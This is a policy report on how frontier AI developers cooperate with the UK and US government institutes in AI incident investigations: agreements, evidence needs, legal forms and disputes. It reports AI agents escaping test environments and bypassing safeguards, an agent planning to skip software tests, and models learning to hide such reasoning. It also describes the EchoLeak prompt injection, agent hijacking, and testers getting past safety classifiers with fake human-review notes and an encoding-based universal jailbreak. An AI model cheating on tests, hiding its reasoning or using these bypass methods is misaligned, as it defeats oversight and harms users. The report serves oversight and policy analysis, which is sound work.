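# Pre-agreed terms for developer cooperation in government AI incident investigations

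## What an investigator needs from a developer when a model fails

Two government bodies, one in Britain and one in the United States, test the most advanced AI models, often before public release. They do this under agreements with the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which policymakers call frontier developers. The original aim was to learn what a new model could do before it reached users. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes how AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards in 2026. After events like these, officials need to find out what happened and why, which is a different job from testing.

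### The two institutes

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute (from here on, the UK institute) in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) gives the reasons for founding it. The companies that built the most advanced systems did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also need sensitive knowledge that only governments have. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its page on the institute now places it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

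The US government announced its counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in the same month of 2023. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI in autumn 2026. NIST describes the institute as industry's main point of contact in government. Its tasks include unclassified evaluations of what models can do in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons.

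Neither institute can order a company to do anything. The British institute's founding paper states that it is "not a regulator" and bears no responsibility for decisions to release a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that, three years later, the institute still has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, and that this goodwill was not enough for 17 days in autumn 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold new models back. More important for incident investigations, the Commons committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident at all. NIST's list of the US institute's tasks includes voluntary agreements and standards, but no power to demand anything.

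The UK and US institutes are also small. The UK's AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding on its website. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) put the US institute's funding for the year at about $10 million and reported that Anthropic alone could soon be worth $900 billion. The UK institute pays at most £145,000 below senior level, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

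### What counts as a failure

The most exact official vocabulary comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued in October 2026 for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser, and act over many steps towards a goal. *Key Practices* defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that break written or implied limits the operator set to confine the task or to keep humans in charge of it. A near miss is an event that causes no control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

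An action is "uninstructed" here if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent carries out commands that an attacker hid in a web page, known as prompt injection, that is a security failure, but the agencies do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident need not hurt anyone, and it can happen in development or testing without affecting any outside party.

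The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident by the harm it causes: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property or the environment. An agent that escapes its test environment but does no damage has therefore caused a control incident but not an OECD incident, while the reverse is true of a chatbot whose bad advice injures someone. An investigator may have to examine either kind, and needs much the same records for both.

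### Reconstructing a failure

In 2025, outside researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send a victim an email containing hidden instructions, and when Copilot processed it, the underlying model could reveal the victim's confidential data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use the case to ask what an outsider would need to explain it, and their paper gives the fullest available list of the evidence an investigation requires.

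An investigator first needs to establish exactly which system failed, and a product name is not enough because developers change the model behind it. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes that had each looked good alone may have combined to produce the flattery. The investigator therefore needs the precise version, a log of changes from the previous version, and the settings in use at the time. Those settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the random seed, a number that determines the outcome of those random choices.

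The investigator next needs the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users could see only the strange answers. xAI said the cause was a change to the system prompt that directed a specific response on a political topic.

The investigator also needs the conversation and everything else that entered the model, including the user's messages, web pages, documents and, in the EchoLeak case, the email. The developer should also provide the reasoning trace, the working text that many models produce before they answer. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's trace revealed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But traces do not always reflect how a model arrived at its output, and penalising a model for such reasoning during training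 can teach it to hide the behaviour. How far to trust a trace therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, so the investigator needs details of that training too.

When an agent fails, investigators also need logs from the surrounding software that assembles prompts, runs filters and passes requests to tools, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding did not pass it the complete error messages, and only a log of each component would reveal this. Tool records should cover what the agent tried to do, which credentials it used and where they came from, and the state of the tool before and after. The developer will not have all of this information. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a tool's provider may have a better view of the tool's effects, and investigators may have to combine the logs of several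 agents when one continues another's work.

An investigator needs training and safeguard records because the fault may have no single location. Microsoft writes in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that the root cause "is not a line of code" but a probability distribution shaped by training data, context and user inputs. It also warns that a gap in a safety classifier (a filter that screens a model's inputs or outputs) can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. An investigator would use the filter's logs to find the other cases.

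With all this, the investigator can try to reproduce the failure. The same prompt may give different results each time, so the investigator needs many runs on the same model version in the same software environment. If the developer has deleted that version, nobody can run these tests. Serious cases may also justify "grey-box" or "white-box" access, meaning a partial or full view of the model's internals.

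Ezell and colleagues concentrate on technical records, but the aviation accident-analysis scheme they cite also traces errors back to poor supervision and organisational influences. For an AI developer, evidence of these causes would consist of internal messages, release approvals, test results that staff saw before launch, and the recollections of the people involved. Investigators need engineers both as witnesses and to explain what the fields in a log mean.

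Very little of this material exists outside the developer. Users can report their settings, permissions and installed software, and deployers, the businesses that build a model into their own products, hold some conversations. Public advisories on EchoLeak described what happened, but readers could not tell from them whether Copilot's model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Those two faults probably call for different repairs. Public incident databases do not supply this information either, since they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions.

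Developers also keep this material for a limited time. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that developers extend when an inquiry looks likely. This is one form of evidence preservation, which means keeping logs, model versions and messages unchanged so that investigators can examine them later. It works only if somebody requests it before the developer deletes the material.

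### Four questions about cooperation

The developer holds the evidence, so an outside investigation depends on terms that the two sides either agreed beforehand or have to improvise during the crisis. Four questions cover most of those terms.

1. Who provides the staff?
2. Who sees which data?
3. Who decides what to publish?
4. Who is independent of whom?

Staffing an investigation is hard because the people best able to read the logs work for the company being investigated. Their help makes the inquiry faster, but it also means relying on employees with a stake in the result. Otherwise, a hundred government specialists must learn an unfamiliar system from its documentation.

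Public accounts differ on what the UK institute learns about model development. The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created, while the institute's website claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both statements could be accurate if the access is partial, so the terms should specify what it includes. User conversations raise a further difficulty because they contain private information about people who never agreed to an investigation.

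The UK institute already chooses which research to publish, and it shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies. Institutes and developers also draw on the same small pool of people, which raises questions about independence. Former OpenAI and Google employees work at the UK institute, and its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic who sold his stake after joining. Selling shares addresses the financial conflict, but an institute still needs to stay on good terms with a company whose next model it hopes to test.

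### Testing and investigating

The two institutes' work with developers is mostly testing. Testers receive a model, sometimes a reduced-safeguard version, which has some protections removed so that they can measure what it can do. They choose the questions and generate the evidence themselves. In a session observed by The New York Times, four specialists at the UK institute sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The institute passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This testing doesn't involve anyone's private conversations, and the company has a strong incentive to help because it learns of a weakness before an attacker exploits it.

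An investigator works from an event that has already happened and a prompt that someone else chose. The evidence is in the company's files, mixed with customers' data, and may later be used in a lawsuit. A company that was glad to have its model tested may therefore take legal advice before handing over logs.

Investigating a model's failure overlaps with testing the model, because rerunning a failure is a kind of test. Ezell and colleagues point to the US and UK AI Safety Institutes' pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 as a template for giving investigators access. That arrangement would cover access to the model, but not to the logs, training records or internal messages.

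Both governments have suggested a wider role. The British founding paper foresaw some evaluations after release, drawing on usage data and incident reports, and suggested a clear process for companies to disclose information to the bodies responsible for public safety. US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover "post-deployment assessments" as well as testing before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But assessing a deployed model, meaning one that people outside the developer can use, is still only testing unless the agreement also gives access to the developer's records.

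American work specifically on incidents has so far produced guidance. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, lists recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction as a planned line of work. The November bulletin that followed, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still includes evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

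### The legal forms cooperation can take

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do. Courts will not usually enforce one, and either side can generally withdraw. An MoU is therefore quick to sign but offers little protection if relations between the parties become strained.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract that US statute allows a federal laboratory to make with an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money, and it can keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years. Congress designed CRADAs for joint research, so the parties have a duty to help with an inquiry only if they write one into the agreement.

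A statutory duty binds a company whether or not it has signed an agreement. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Britain has no equivalent law for frontier AI. In October 2026, however, the government tabled a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

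A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony, issued by a court or a body with the legal power to do so, and a court can punish refusal. Neither institute can issue one. Subpoenas also tend to arrive late, and a company that deletes conversations after 30 days may no longer have logs from the week in question.

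## The US agreements with frontier developers, 2024 to 2026

The US institute deals with frontier developers mainly through memoranda of understanding (MoUs). It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The fullest official account of them is still the NIST press release announcing them, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under each MoU, the institute would receive the company's major new models before and after their public release, and the two would jointly research how to measure a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

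Neither company risked much by signing, because the memoranda were voluntary and carried no penalties. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* compared them with SB-1047, a California AI safety bill that would have penalized violations and was then awaiting the governor's decision. The governor vetoed the bill the following month.

### From two memoranda to five agreements

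The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, kept the agreements but revised them. In May 2026 a spokesperson said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new versions reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy paper of July 2025, so the renegotiation took place between then and May 2026. Officials have not said which clauses changed.

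In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements the same week with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the institute convenes from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST said it had drafted them to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

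Accounts differ on whether developers have to supply reduced-safeguard versions. NIST wrote that they "frequently" do so, which describes a practice rather than an obligation. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide models with limited or no guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The 2024 press release doesn't mention removing safeguards. NIST's wording is the safer guide because NIST is a signatory, and on that reading a developer could decline to supply such a version without breaking any known term.

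Most of what NIST has disclosed is a list of activities that the agreements allow. The list does not cover what happens if a company stops doing them. NIST has also not mentioned incidents, logs, evidence preservation or access to staff, so nothing it has published indicates that "post-deployment assessment" goes beyond testing.

### Requests for the text

None of the five agreements appears to be public in full. The lawsuit closest to this subject concerns a different document, written by the White House.

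On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a process for deciding which frontier models count as "covered", and a voluntary framework for reviewing those models before release. The White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the framework is meant to set requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. An investigator would need most of those rules too, so the text might show how the government and the companies divide control of sensitive material.

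Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that monitors the executive branch, tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), sent on 7 August, asked for the complete framework, the names of participating and invited companies, and the legal authority behind it. The group made similar requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and industry find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The requests went to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. None went to NIST or asked for the institute's memoranda with developers, so the outcome cannot settle whether those memoranda are exempt from disclosure.

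The agencies were slow to reply. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by the lawyer who sent the requests, recounts that the cyber director's office blamed limited resources for a delay, and that the science office would not open attachments and wanted the request pasted into an email. It adds that the Treasury and the export bureau had not acknowledged receipt by 1 September. Protect Democracy sued that day. The organisation argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, with no oversight from Congress. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) was the first to report a letter in which groups from both left and right also asked the administration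 to release the framework.

The answer came on 30 October, after Protect Democracy had agreed to narrow its request. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal:

| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
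| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security; another statute; privileged deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 pages | Privileged deliberations |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a covered model | 46 pages | National security; another statute; confidential commercial information |

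The national security exemption applies only to properly classified records. According to El-Mallawany, the White House reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. If that is right, officials either classified the text after finishing it or claimed an exemption that does not apply. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the point.

The government's reasoning for withholding the trusted partners' names matters more for incident investigations. It withheld them partly because it had derived them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The case for protecting logs of what those customers typed into a failed model would probably be at least as strong. A company that hands over logs therefore has some assurance that a newspaper cannot obtain them by request, but the public has little chance of checking an investigator's conclusions against the evidence.

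### What a research contract would give an investigator

NIST's research contracts are easier to examine because a published statute governs them. The agency runs a consortium on AI measurement and standards, which it renamed from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026. Any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply, and NIST requires the members it selects to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Unlike the memoranda, this agreement covers shared research among many members, and an organisation can join without submitting an unreleased model for government testing. But it is the closest thing to a readable contract between NIST and an AI company, and it shows what the law would and would not provide if a member's deployed model failed and the institute wanted to investigate.

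The CRADA statute (15 U.S.C. § 3710a) allows the outside partner to contribute staff, as the laboratory can, and also money, which the laboratory can't. A developer's engineers could therefore help government scientists interpret the logs, and the developer could pay part of the cost. That would ease the institute's shortage of specialists, but the company would be helping to fund an investigation of itself. The statute requires agencies to make sure that their conduct rules cover conflicts of interest likely to arise from these agreements, such as those involving present or former employees who negotiate them. It doesn't forbid a company's staff from helping to explain their own company's failure, or require them to take part.

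The statute has two rules on commercial information, and both would apply in an investigation. The laboratory may never disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner. For up to five years, the laboratory's director may also withhold information that the joint work produces, even from freedom of information requests, if it would have counted as confidential had the company supplied it.

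Suppose investigators rerun a failed prompt a thousand times and the agent ignores its limits in 30 of the runs. Because that figure comes from the joint work, the director could publish it at once or withhold it until the five years were up. If the investigators then use the developer's records to trace the fault to a step in training, and those records are trade secrets, the laboratory cannot publish them at all. It could report how often the failure recurs but might have to leave out why. The statute has no special rule for users' private conversations.

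The parties have to settle most of the rest themselves. The statute sets no deadline for publishing findings and does not specify whether the company may read a draft first, or for how long. It also leaves liability to the contract, although a company's lawyers would raise liability first after an incident. They would want terms establishing that handing over logs admits no fault and deciding who pays if investigators rerun a dangerous agent and it does damage again. The statute sets no minimum notice period for withdrawal either, so a developer whose contract allowed immediate withdrawal could leave when investigators most needed the records.

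Signing a new contract during the crisis might not be quick either. An agency head may reserve 30 days to reject a CRADA or demand changes to it. The company in section 1's example deletes conversations after 30 days, so this review alone could take long enough for the evidence to be deleted.

The text of a second NIST agreement is also public. Companies sign this data transfer agreement when they submit chatbots to ARIA, a NIST programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. In NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, the agency promises not to use the programme to test systems for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". The clause makes sense for research, since companies submit systems more freely if nothing they reveal can lead to a penalty. A similar clause in the memoranda would put an incident investigation outside their scope, even if every other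 term seemed to allow it.

### The 2025 safeguard tests

The best-documented work under the agreements took place in 2025, when the US and UK institutes tested the protections on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) briefly summarizes this work and refers readers to the companies' own posts for details.

OpenAI gave the US institute early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and browse the web for a user. The institute's researchers used this time to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found two security flaws. OpenAI at first thought the flaws were impossible to exploit, but the researchers got around its defences by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. Their attack worked about half the time. It would have let a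 skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with reduced safeguards, and the reasoning traces of the internal monitor that screens for dangerous requests. The testers sent back more than a dozen detailed reports.

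Both institutes tested Anthropic's safety classifiers by attacking them. Government testers got past an early version by adding notes that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests, by encoding harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic patched the first weakness. It responded to the jailbreak by redesigning the structure of its safeguards, because blocking that one method would have left others open. The company gave the testers classifier scores as well as access to the models during this work.

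Those scores and monitor traces are the nearest precedent for the records an incident investigation needs. A company that can share them within weeks to improve a product could technically share them after a failure. But sharing them was much easier under these agreements, with no customer data involved and no lawsuit in prospect. Each company also gave its own account of its weaknesses, after fixing them. Companies would find it harder to be so open about a failure already in the news.

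### An institute without a director or reports

In 2026 the institute's position weakened while its workload grew. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April and left after four days; Axios noted reports that officials had forced the departure. Chris Fall took over and announced the May agreements, but resigned after a few months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, reports that the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. It adds that staff have left and that the institute's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

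The institute also stopped publishing its evaluations. In late 2024 it and the UK institute had published joint findings on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in 2026 it had published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with its rivals on nine public benchmarks and a private one. By June, news organisations were reporting that officials had told the institute to stop. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser about these news reports and called for publication to resume (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The AP dates the first questions from Congress to August, but Budd's letter came earlier.

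Nobody has publicly explained the halt. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. Security may be part of the reason, because a detailed report on how a model helps with hacking could also help hackers. Jake Taylor, the institute's founding director, rejected that argument as a general rule in an August essay that El-Mallawany summarises. He argued that the government should build public, standardised testing tools, and that the value of trusted and independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosure.

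The AP also reported that, according to two former government officials, the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and neither the White House nor the institute has confirmed the arrangement. Critics told the AP they feared officials would soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. More money would help staff an incident investigation, but the reporting line would let the White House shape an inquiry into companies it negotiates with, including the signatories of its September 2026 voluntary safety pact.

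Congress could make the institute's position more secure. In June the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the institute into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. That is a good sign for cooperation, but if the institute relies on the companies it examines to argue for its budget, it will be in an awkward position when one of them has an accident.

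### What the agreements settle

The known terms on staff cover only the government's side. The institute does the testing, and experts from other agencies may join. No published term commits a developer to make engineers available for interviews or to explain its logs. The 2025 work shows how much companies will share for a test, but not for an incident investigation. The institute has no permanent director, so it would also have to decide who leads an investigation before it could ask a company for anything.

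The agreements are clearest on access to models, which covers versions from before and after release. Under the published terms, an investigator could ask for the model that failed but would have no stated right to records such as the conversation in which it failed. Classified testing allows the government to compare a model's behaviour with secret intelligence about threats, but a company engineer without security clearance could not see the results, and officials would have to declassify any findings before publishing them.

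The agreements probably did not cause the changes in what the institute publishes. It had agreements with the same two developers throughout, yet it published reports on American models in 2024, left the companies to give the details in 2025 and published nothing after the halt in 2026. The renegotiated memoranda could contain a new restriction, but Budd's letter concerns a reported order to the institute, which suggests a decision inside the government. If so, the institute might not release a full public account of an incident even if the developer consented.

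None of the announced terms protects the institute's independence from developers or the White House. A developer can refuse to submit its next model, and the White House can redirect the institute's staff, as it reportedly has. The White House has also asked developers to let American testers examine models before the UK institute does, which leaves fewer outside bodies able to check a US finding on a new model. An independent investigator would need a term that let it open an inquiry without the consent of the company or the White House, and no published part of the five agreements contains such a term.

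## The UK memoranda and the loss of early access in September 2026

The British government has published its memoranda with frontier developers on its website. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the UK institute at the time, agreed one with Anthropic in February, one with OpenAI in July and one with Google DeepMind in December. All three are short, and only a few sentences in each concern the institute. The rest mostly covers subjects such as AI in public services, computing infrastructure and tools for scientists.

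### The three texts

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. Its main project is to help citizens find government information and services online, which is the only kind of "access" the text mentions. On security, the two sides say they will "continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's existing partnership with the institute, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and reduce those risks. They also plan to draw on the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models across the economy, which might show trends but would not help anyone reconstruct a single conversation that went wrong.

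DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has a section headed "technical information exchange", which says that OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand capabilities and security risks and to reduce those risks. The specific activities follow the words "may include", so OpenAI could do none of them and still keep to the text. They are a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, work to spread knowledge of the models across government, joint safety research and the development of safeguards.

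DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) commits Google DeepMind to giving the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". No other line in the three documents commits a developer to give the institute a model. The two sides also plan joint research on safety, security and societal resilience, and an "enhanced" exchange of information about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks.

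The meaning of "priority" is unclear. Google might be offering the institute access to its models before the public or before other governments, or it might only be offering to handle the institute's requests for technical help first. The same memorandum also gives British scientists "priority access" to research tools such as WeatherNext, a forecasting model, and there the phrase does not suggest a right to inspect the model after a bad forecast. The parties also did not specify how long before a launch the institute would receive a model or whether Google would supply versions with reduced safeguards.

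| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Access to models | None mentioned | None mentioned | "Priority technical access" |
| Research with the institute | Existing collaboration continues | "May" explore collaborations | Joint research on safety, security and resilience |
| Information exchange | Economic usage data only | "May" include a new sharing programme | "Enhanced" exchange on capabilities and risks |
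| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months from the last signature |
| Legal status | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding |

The Google memorandum runs until about December 2028 if its last signature came around the time of publication. The other two have no end date, but either side can stop cooperating at any time. All three are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so they do not affect any contract the parties have signed. The government could therefore have a binding contract with one of these companies about its models, and the memorandum would not show it.

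### Terms an investigator would look for

None of the three texts contains the word "incident" or covers logs, evidence preservation or what a company should do after a deployed model fails. The closest passage is Google's offer to help identify and fix "threats at scale", which concerns using AI to defend British networks, not faults in Google's own models.

The memoranda mention company staff once, saying that Google DeepMind "may offer engineering expertise" to government departments and to the Incubator for AI, a government team, to improve public services. They contain no term an investigator could cite to interview the engineers behind a failed model. They also contain no term on publication, so the institute has not promised to keep its findings confidential and the companies have not agreed to let it release any of their material.

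The conflict-of-interest term in the Google memorandum concerns procurement. Neither party intends to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in future government purchases. A typical conflict would arise if a supplier advised a department on what it needed and then bid to provide it. An incident investigation would raise a different kind of conflict. Under the same memorandum, Google DeepMind will try to develop a version of Gemini, its main model, based on England's national curriculum. If that version gave schoolchildren dangerous advice, the government would be investigating a product it had helped bring into schools, and the procurement term would not address doubts about the result.

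The data clause could cause more trouble in practice. DSIT and Google agreed not to process personal data between them without an appropriate data sharing agreement. This matters little in testing, but the logs of a real failure contain users' private conversations. Even if Google wanted to hand over those logs on the first day, the two sides would need a data sharing agreement first. Nothing in the memorandum stops them from drafting one now. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts have no such clause, but data protection law covers British users' conversations, and the companies' lawyers would probably ask for a similar agreement.

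### The agreements behind the memoranda

None of these documents is the agreement under which the institute tests unreleased models. The Anthropic memorandum refers to the company's "partnership" with the institute and the OpenAI memorandum to an "existing partnership", so the institute was already working with both companies on other terms. Those terms are not public, but they presumably cover confidentiality and security, since a company would be rash to hand over an unreleased model without such protections. They could conceivably cover failures too.

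Google DeepMind also has a second memorandum, which AISI describes on its website as "a new research MOU". This one covers research with the institute, while the DSIT memorandum also covers schools, laboratories and fusion data.

The two governments also have an agreement with each other, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology. In it, they say they will advance the partnership between their institutes by working on measurement and standards, improving their understanding of the most advanced models and "exchanging talent". Exchanging staff could be useful in an incident that touched both countries. But the wording is about as firm as that of the company memoranda, and the agreement did not prevent the loss of early access in September 2026.

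### What ministers and the institute disclose

In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers had sounded more forthcoming a year earlier, when Kyle promised in a 2025 letter to keep both Houses of Parliament updated on the institute's work.

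MPs have also had trouble reaching the institute directly. Byrne (2026), the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, complained on 7 September that his members had asked in July for a meeting and heard nothing definite for almost two months. They were then offered a date in the party conference recess, when they could not attend. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, a less sensitive topic than others the institute deals with.

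The institute has been more open about its results than ministers have been about its access. In April it published an evaluation of an Anthropic model's hacking skills. In August it disclosed a failure of its own in AISI's *Incident Report*, published one week after its security team noticed that agents under test were acting against real people and organisations. Whether a developer could have blocked the April evaluation depends on the unpublished testing terms.

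The institute's civil servants come under the general civil service rules on declaring business interests, which are aimed at people with shares or outside jobs. Those rules do less to address the institute's closeness to politicians and AI companies, which dates from its founding. The New York Times traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models it now tests. As of May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time. Her double role presumably got technical findings to the top of government quickly, but it would look worse in an inquiry into a company that the prime minister was trying to attract to Britain.

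### Mythos 5.1

In the spring the institute's access to Anthropic's models looked secure. In April it evaluated a preview of Claude Mythos, which became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Under President Trump's June executive order, the US government's voluntary review was to come before any other "trusted partner" saw a model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. Ten days after the White House published the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The dispute was partly about a jailbreak that officials thought an adversary could exploit. The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

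On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners could use. It had not given the model to the UK institute beforehand. The Financial Times broke the story and reported that comparable American organisations had received access; The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason, but one clue is its launch announcement, which said the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to domestic and international partners.

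The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its release. Narayan had declined to give this kind of running commentary in January. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the withheld model. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

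Outside government, people disagreed about how much the loss of early access meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come" and thought no British AI strategy should rely on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. The optimistic view was that withholding one model might be an isolated decision, since OpenAI had just submitted Astra. The Next Web suggested watching whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached the AI Security Institute before release.

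### The US-first request

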